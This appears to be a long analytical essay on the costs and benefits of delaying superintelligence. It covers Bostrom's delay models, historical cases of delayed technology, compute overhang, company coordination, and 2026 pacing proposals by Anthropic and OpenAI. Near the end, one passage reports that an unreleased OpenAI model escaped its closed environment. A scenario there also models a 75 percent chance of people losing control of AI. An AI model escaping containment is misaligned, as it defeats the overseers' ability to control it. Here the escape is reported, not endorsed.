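Most of the benefit in these models comes from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay would rise from eight months to almost 11 years.

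Even with only a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years of life, and no gain otherwise, the best delay would be just under three years. Slow clinical trials would matter less. If the treatments arrived ten years after launch, the best delay would grow only from eight months to nine, because delaying the launch would also delay the treatments.

Ordinary medical research could change the answer much more. If doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for a safer launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where a capable system already exists and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if slower ageing lowers death rates beforehand. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper about how urgently people need superintelligence. The result also gives anyone who wants to slow AI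 a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom is well known for an opposing argument. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated how many people could live around the stars in our part of the universe. Even on his most conservative estimate, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them. On an impersonal view, this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

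He concluded the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years wastes only a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction would waste all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, one percent of that future is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

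The two papers disagree because they compare the same reduction in risk with different losses. Suppose again that waiting a year lowers the risk from 20 to 18 percent. On the impersonal view, humanity loses a billionth of its future by waiting. On the person-affecting view, 2.5 percent of the people who count die before the launch. If a tenth of the remaining risk disappeared every year and nothing else threatened humanity, the best wait would be about 160 years on the impersonal view and eight months in Bostrom's basic model.

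The new paper works out in detail a passage from the 2003 paper, so he hasn't simply changed his mind. The 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view, and said that someone who held it should care about speed if there was a fair chance that people alive now would live to benefit.

Many of us probably care about both existing and future people, and even a modest concern for future people makes a large difference to how long we should wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for existing people is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of 18.6 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who might come later, they could wait about 20 years and cut the risk to 6.3 percent. That would still be a sacrifice, because hundreds of millions more people would die before the launch.

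### The measured costs of nuclear shutdowns

Bostrom's figures are assumptions about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have estimated what happened when governments slowed or stopped some older technologies.

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and imported more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared these regions and found that where prices rose more, people bought less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. That was more than the 1,232 deaths they cited from the evacuation around the plant.

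The comparison with the evacuation doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, since closing other reactors could only prevent a future accident. The price effect is also hard to isolate, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that this campaign raised deaths on very hot days, as people used less air conditioning. The government could therefore have prevented some of these deaths even with the reactors closed, for instance by paying for old people's heating and telling them to keep cool.

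Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly power plant data to predict how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $12 billion a year in total. In the 2022 journal version, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, but still found that it exceeded any reasonable estimate of the cost of the accidents and waste that Germany had avoided.

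Their result assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the closures, but supporters of the closures argue that they encouraged this growth. If so, the closures did less harm in the long run than the estimate suggests, although this wouldn't have helped people who were breathing coal smoke in 2012.

### Golden Rice and thalidomide

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade by not introducing the rice. Using a model of option value, they also calculated that the delay would have been reasonable only if the government had believed the rice would do at least $199 million of damage a year. They inferred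 that figure from the delay and did not measure any actual danger.

The estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from about 2000. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a much better one only in 2005. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture, argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because breeders were still struggling to get good yields, not because activists opposed it. If they are right, regulation caused much less of the loss. Regulation and lawsuits still clearly mattered later. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024.

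The sedative thalidomide is the best-known case in which delay prevented harm. A company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, when doctors in West Germany and Britain were already prescribing it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where doctors had given samples to patients.

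When Kelsey first held up thalidomide, she didn't know it caused malformations. One of her early concerns was nerve damage in adults. Her caution worked because countries in Europe and elsewhere were using the drug and discovered the harm within about a year. If every country had waited without running better tests, they would have learned nothing from the delay.

The disaster led Congress to pass a stricter drug law in 1962, which had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Other economists replied that the number was already falling before 1962, so the law can't have caused the whole drop.

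### From reactors and drugs to AI

These cases show that delay is not automatically the safe choice. They also show how easily people overlook the victims of delay, as Sunstein argued. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had caused the harm, but nobody can name the Germans who died because a coal plant ran for longer.

These four cases can't show whether governments usually delay too much or too little, because researchers tend to study famous failures, which are not a fair sample of regulation. They also can't settle how to treat a risk of extinction. A reactor accident in Germany could have killed many people but not everyone, so its expected harm was small enough for the deaths from coal to exceed it. People disagree about how large the risk of extinction from AI is.

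The benefits of superintelligence are also less certain. Germany's reactors were already producing electricity, so economists could estimate what replaced it. The number of lives superintelligence might save is a forecast. Each year 62 million people die, so a one-year delay could lose at most that many lives, even if superintelligence would have stopped every death from the day it launched.

Germany's experience suggests that governments can reduce the harm from a delay by considering what people will use instead. A government that paused the training of the most capable general systems could still approve AI tools that read scans or design drugs, and could spend more on medical research in the meantime. Fewer people would then die because of the pause, though patients whom only superintelligence could have saved would still lose their chance.

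## Risks that build up during a delay

On the impersonal view, a few years' delay matters little compared with the risk of extinction. But something other than AI could cause extinction during the delay.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes dangers that build up during a delay from dangers of the technological advance itself. State hazard accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to fire brings another chance of war. Step hazard comes from moving to a new level of capability, however long the move takes. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could have, the test would have been just as dangerous ten years later, unless they had used the time to discover the problem.

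### What slowing adds

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds the two hazards together:

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is the level of capability, h(F) is the danger per unit of time from having systems at that level in the world, t′(F) is how long development spends at each level, and k(F) is the danger of advancing. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down increases the state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged, because only the state hazard depends on time.

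Suppose AI passes through ten levels and spends a year at each. Each year carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe and each step a 1 percent risk, so H is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 14 percent. At half the speed, the state hazard doubles to 0.10, which raises H to 0.20 and the overall chance to 18 percent. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra ten years to make AI safer, and their work would have to cut H over the whole path by more than a quarter.

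During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. The state hazard includes any danger from AI systems already in use, so a pause is riskier if those systems are dangerous.

### When to stop waiting

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* traces its test for a worthwhile delay partly to Damon Binder's 2021 model. The rule behind that model follows from a few assumptions. Suppose people can launch superintelligence at any time. The launch kills everyone with probability p, and if it succeeds, it ends every other danger of extinction. Safety research lowers p at a proportional rate d. Until the launch, other dangers may kill everyone, with a yearly hazard of h.

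Over a short wait, the launch becomes safer at a rate of d × p a year. But people may also die out before a launch that would have succeeded, which costs them h × (1 − p) a year. Waiting pays as long as

d × p > h × (1 − p), or equivalently p > h / (h + d)

If the launch risk is 20 percent today, d is 10 percent a year and h is 0.2 percent a year, people should launch when the risk reaches 0.002 / 0.102, or about 2 percent. That takes about 23 years. The table shows how the answer changes with the background hazard.

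| Background hazard per year | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best wait | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 23 years | 94% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

The last row uses the yearly chance of death for an average person with 40 years left. Someone who wants only to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence should therefore launch immediately, while someone who wants humanity to survive should wait decades. Bostrom's model for existing people gave a delay of eight months using nearly the same figures.

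This arithmetic is only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities. Natural disasters contribute very little to the background hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite an estimate that the yearly chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000. Dangers that people create are much harder to estimate. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that humanity had about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, including one in ten from AI. The non-AI risk is roughly 7 percent a century, or a little under 0.1 percent a year, so on his figures the best wait would be slightly more than 30 years. Bostrom also thought the state hazards of a world without superintelligence were low compared with the step hazard of building it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on his book.

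The rule also assumes that a launch either succeeds completely or kills everyone, that nobody else launches first, and that AI causes no danger before the launch. If AI systems already in use raised the yearly hazard from 0.2 to 1 percent, the best wait would fall from 23 years to eight. Research must also keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year for decades, which is a lot to expect. But with a launch risk of 20 percent and a yearly background hazard of 0.2 percent, at least a short wait is worthwhile if research removes only slightly more than 0.8 percent of the remaining risk a year.

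People who want to slow AI therefore have a reason to reduce other risks too. If better defences against pandemics and nuclear war halved the background hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, people could reasonably wait seven years longer, and their chance of survival would rise from 94 to 96 percent.

### Getting through a dangerous period faster

State hazard can also be a reason to speed up technological development. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

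In the simplest model in the 2024 version of their paper, the yearly risk of extinction depends only on the level of technology. Suppose that risk is 0.2 percent for the next 100 years and zero after that. Humanity then has about an 82 percent chance of survival. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts only 50 years and the chance of survival rises to about 90 percent. If technology stops where it is, the risk stays at 0.2 percent a year, and humanity has only about a 14 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

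Going back to an earlier level of technology wouldn't help either. The world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people returning to it would largely have to relive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs. If they repeated the century often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

Faster growth may still increase the danger over the next few years, because it brings forward dangerous technologies as well as safe ones. In slides on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technological development. This reverses the usual view that people who care about the distant future should want slower progress.

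The argument depends on the danger eventually fading. If it never fades, extinction is certain at any speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that writers mostly assert that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" without defending the claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's defence is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their model, the yearly danger is proportional to

A^α × x^β, with β greater than α

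A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest to reduce the danger. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves, so the danger is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)², or one half.

As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, which gives them more reason to spend on safety. They might still prefer to spend all the gains on themselves, but if this effect is strong enough, the danger first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk "Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. People who expect a better future also have a reason to spend more on safety now.

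### Why faster AI may not be safer

These results apply when technology as a whole speeds up, including whatever makes people safer. A company that doubles the speed of AI research does not also double the speed at which legislatures write laws or biologists build defences against pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the danger more than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also suggests that several years of such selective delay could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

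Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which that difference is fatal. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the danger from any given technology by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total danger over all future time stays finite, and humanity may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total danger grows without limit, so extinction is certain. The conclusion that faster growth is safer therefore holds only if safety measures speed up too.

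In the discussion below *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, commenters on a 2019 draft doubted that wealth would produce this response. Even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The response could also come too late. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), people may underestimate the risk from AI and fail to reduce it if AI systems' values become locked in before anyone recognises the danger. Governments have often cleaned up polluted air and water, but nobody could repair the damage after human extinction.

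Step hazard limits the argument further. If each new technology has a fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, developing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. But rushing could make each step more dangerous, for instance if researchers begin the next experiment before they understand the last one. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* accepts that faster growth then raises the step hazard, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. It adds that the safest growth rate is still above zero if there is any state hazard.

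Technological progress can be much slower than it is today without stopping. Suppose a certain amount of progress at today's speed carries 2 points of state hazard and 8 points of step hazard, and that the step hazard for that amount of progress is proportional to the speed.

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Today's | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Half today's | 4 | 4 | 8 |
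| A quarter of today's | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The safest speed in this invented example is half of today's. If the hazards were swapped, with 8 points of state hazard and 2 of step hazard, the safest speed would be twice today's. So 2PM, a newsletter for business executives, goes too far when it concludes from the paper that slowing technology usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* concludes more carefully that standing still has its own dangers but isn't always more dangerous than progress. For AI, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is a good objection to stopping forever but a much weaker one to slowing down for a few years while safety research continues.

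### How much danger prosperity is worth

People might accept a more dangerous pace because it also makes them richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk they should accept in return. In his simple model, each year of using AI raises consumption but carries a chance of killing everyone, and people choose how many years to use it. They should stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

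The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. On the right, g is the growth in consumption from using AI and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption at the start. Then g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI once it reaches 10.

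How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years. Their consumption would grow about 55-fold, and they would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run about a 4 percent risk of extinction. In that case even infinite consumption would improve life by only a sixth, so an extinction risk above one in seven would never be worth taking.

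Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, since another healthy year at 90 may be worth about as much as one at 40. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance of death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and people discounted later years by 1 percent a year. Most people would then have reason to accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25 percent, even if AI made nobody richer. That is more than they would accept for infinite wealth in the cautious case. Anyone who defends a fast pace on economic grounds should therefore explain how much of the benefit comes from extra consumption and how much from better health. Like Bostrom's calculation for existing people, this one leaves out future generations.

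Jones's simple model also treats stopping as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that stopping is safe only if existing technology poses no danger of extinction. If AI would end some existing danger, people should accept more risk from AI than his rule implies. But his model also assumes that people can stop using AI whenever they like. They may not be able to, and in that case they should accept less risk than the rule implies.

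His model does not include the option of pausing first to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had made it miss the best pauses, and that the corrected code found that pausing was better than not pausing in some cases. Results that change so much after a correction are a poor basis for choosing the length of a real pause.

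### How a pause can lead to a jump

A pause can also make change less gradual. Suppose governments halt the training of more capable models for a year, but companies keep buying chips. A company whose computing power doubles every six months will have four times as much when the pause ends. Without the pause, it might have trained a new model every three months, each with 41 percent more computing power than the last. After the pause, it could go straight to a model trained with four times as much computing power as its previous one. Writers on AI call this built-up capacity an "overhang".

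The jump in capabilities after a pause grows quickly with the length of the pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates this worry with a five-year ban on progress, after which capabilities grow extremely fast, or even jump, until they return to their earlier trend. Users and safety researchers would have no time to learn from the intermediate models. If the hazard of each step rises with speed, the catch-up would also be more dangerous than the growth it replaced.

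But more chips don't necessarily produce an equally large jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether companies would catch up with the old trend after a pause or only resume the old rate of progress. To judge which is more realistic, it considers how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, companies also need better methods and more experience, which take time to develop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) partly supports this. In its model, AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as for training the final models, so a pause that also stopped experiments would leave less to catch up on. However, its data end in 2025, and the relationship may have changed since.

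History doesn't settle the question. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases and found none. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a close case, the World Wide Web, which spread very quickly because many people already had computers and modems. But nobody had paused the web, and few technologies have stopped while their main input kept getting cheaper.

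### How large the overhang would be

Computing power may also build up more slowly than the example assumes. The computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but the amount a company owns can grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's total stock has grown about 2.2-fold a year.

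| Length of pause | Computing power if it doubles every six months | Computing power if it grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2 times the start | 1.5 times |
| One year | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Two years | 16 times | 4.8 times |
| Five years | 1,024 times | 52 times |

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because larger data centres take longer to build. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the building time. This makes a short pause look less worrying, but makes only a modest difference for a five-year pause. A company could also put a larger share of its chips into a single training run, and Epoch AI thinks training runs may keep growing fivefold a year even if the total stock of chips grows more slowly.

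For a time recently, AI companies stopped increasing the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This lull gives some evidence about partial pauses. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes it to the time needed to build data centres and to more efficient ways of turning computing power into performance. Developers kept improving their models with those methods. A ban on very large pretraining runs alone might therefore slow progress less than its supporters hope, which is the main reason it might also leave a smaller overhang than people fear.

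*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause less helpful from the claim that it makes a pause harmful. If companies make up only part of the lost time, safety researchers still gain the rest. To show that the pause does harm, critics have to argue that the later burst of progress is dangerous enough to outweigh that gain.

A burst can reduce the danger because companies spend less time in the stages with the highest state hazard. In one scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an early one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even though researchers learn nothing from it. The same pause raises the danger if it begins after about month 13 of an 18-month period, because companies would then be pausing with systems that are already dangerous. The result also assumes that the step hazard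 for a given amount of progress doesn't rise with speed, an assumption disputed by people who worry about an overhang.

Governments could prevent much of the overhang by limiting chip purchases as well as model training. But companies also need chips to serve their existing customers, so this would hold back useful services too. Alternatively, governments could lift the pause gradually. After a one-year pause, they could let the largest training runs grow by 41 percent every three months, even though companies would already have the chips for a fourfold jump. Progress would then resume in small steps and stay a year behind its old schedule.

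Ending a pause gradually requires governments to keep enforcing a limit after the pause has officially ended, when a company would gain the most, and soonest, by breaking it. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause, but less than six after both had kept to it for two years. The longer the pause lasted, therefore, the less time inspectors would have to notice a violation.

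## Who would have to slow AI, and by what rule

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed that AI companies needed to slow down, but neither wanted to give up its lead to a rival. A duty to slow AI has to apply to someone, but if a company that slows down only loses its place to another, it isn't obvious what slowing down would achieve or why anyone could demand it.

### Should one company slow down alone?

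The usual argument against one company slowing down alone is that its rivals would carry on, so dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon, and a less careful company would build them. Anthropic has defended its own work in this way. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it says that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

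This assumes that the careful company takes the careless one's place. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless company's system a 25 percent chance. If only one of them will build such a system, it is safer for the careful one to do so. But if both build one and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 40 percent.

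The argument also overlooks how much rivals learn from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. These figures come from a forecast and a model, not measurements. Still, AI companies clearly copy one another, so a leader can probably slow down for somewhat longer than its lead suggests without falling behind.

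Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distrusts this style of reasoning. He points out that joining the Manhattan Project also seemed like a way to prevent a greater horror, and he prefers principles that limit the damage if the people following them are wrong. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed. A company that races because it fears a rival should therefore say in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop.

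### Slowing down if others do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the outcome is worth 8 to each of two companies if both slow down, and 4 if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 10 to that company and 2 to the other. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer slowing down together to racing each other.

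But suppose that racing alone is worth only 6, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner too. Then each company does best by slowing down if it expects the other will too. They can solve this problem by promising to slow down together, as long as each can see that the other is keeping the promise.

In the original case a promise isn't enough, because cheating is worth more than keeping it. Inspectors can reverse this by catching more than one cheater in three, if a cheater who gets caught ends up back in a race, which is worth 4.

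A company whose rivals are racing may have no duty to give up its lead, but it does have a duty to slow down if they will too, and to help make that possible. It is easy for a company to say it is willing. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told employees in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. A company that means this can publish how fast its models are improving, let inspectors in and support a binding rule while the race is still on. It can do all of this without falling far behind, so its rivals' behaviour is a poor excuse for not doing it.

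Some duties don't depend on what rivals do. A drug company may not sell a poisonous medicine even if a competitor is about to sell a worse one, and an AI company may not release a system it expects to kill people even if a rival is about to release a more dangerous one.

### Asilomar and the 2023 letter

Biologists once agreed to pause some of their own research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health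 issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

The delay was short and did little harm. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. But Berg's group had advantages that AI companies lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants that officials could withdraw, and no company yet had a product to protect. The scientists also knew what they had to settle before they could resume.

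In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that acknowledged the risks of AI but did not restrict anyone's research.

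Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying those models would have taught researchers little about these dangers. This is a good point about safety research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. In 2026, employees of the leading companies who wanted to be able to slow AI down said the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it.

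### What companies and governments offered in 2026

Those employees wrote the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Fortune (2026) quotes and which 1,224 people had signed by late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories asked for preparation to coordinate and did not yet ask anyone to change pace. The Center for AI Safety describes a more demanding statement, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, in which more than 50,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

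Anthropic's own policy had moved the other way earlier in the year. In February, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. That fits the view that a company need not give up its position if doing so would achieve nothing, but it lets Anthropic decide whether its own lead is significant. It also makes the commitment weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

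In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the proposal, although Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they had developed.

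Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump also rejected the idea. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. Each government therefore has a reason to suspect that a slowdown would help the other.

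In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that this pause had "a real competitive cost", and that the company took it without knowing whether others were following comparable standards. These pauses show that one company can stop for a while and survive, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong, because OpenAI had just lost control of its own systems.

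Both companies made new proposals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed its next round of pretraining by six weeks.

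OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. If outsiders can't check whether a company has reached a threshold, rivals have little reason to trust one another.

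In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his objection to a pause is that others might not comply, and better inspection could overcome it. If he wouldn't, he opposes a pause mainly because he expects AI to be safe and very beneficial, and he needs to defend that expectation. Thezvi also says that the companies, to protect their trade secrets, haven't given evaluators the full access they promised.

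The governments have agreed on less than the companies. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next exchange due by November. Amodei welcomes the channel in his November essay. The channel could help to contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down or to allow inspections of its data centres.

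### Four ways to set the pace

Someone who accepts a duty to slow AI still needs a rule to follow. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed four rules for the United States. The table shows the group's example figures, as reported in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another of Gan's papers.

| Rule | What developers must do | What governments must check | What the public gets |
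|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers | that no chips are training or improving models | plenty of service, but no better models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | give 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to published safety research | how companies use their chips, and whether the safety research is genuine | plenty of service and slower improvement |
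| Lag on research models | use only models at least nine months old for AI research | which models researchers use | slower improvement, mostly later on |
| Cap on risk | keep each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month | the risk itself, through independent assessors | a delay of unknown length |

The minimum shares would leave at most 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. In Gan's model, a company that spends half its computing power on capability research gets through the most critical period in 18 months. At 5 percent, it would take about 33 months. The delay is fairly modest for such a large cut because the company's computing power doubles every six months, and because in the model a tenth of the computing power still gives almost a third of the research speed.

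Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short version of the lag. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by only about 9 percent in two weeks, so Anthropic's researchers would be working with models almost as good as the newest ones. The wait could still be useful if evaluators can find serious problems in that time.

A pause is probably the easiest rule to check, since inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training or improving models. With minimum shares, they have to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The cap on risk limits what people fear, but nobody can measure that risk directly. If two assessors differed as much as the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, one could approve a model whose risk the other put at eight times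 the cap.

### Limiting risk and delay together

A government may also want to limit the delay so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a government can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a maximum delay.

Gan's scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped, so the government allows a 12-month delay, which extends the total to 30 months. It caps the combined risk from three companies at just under 5 percent a month.

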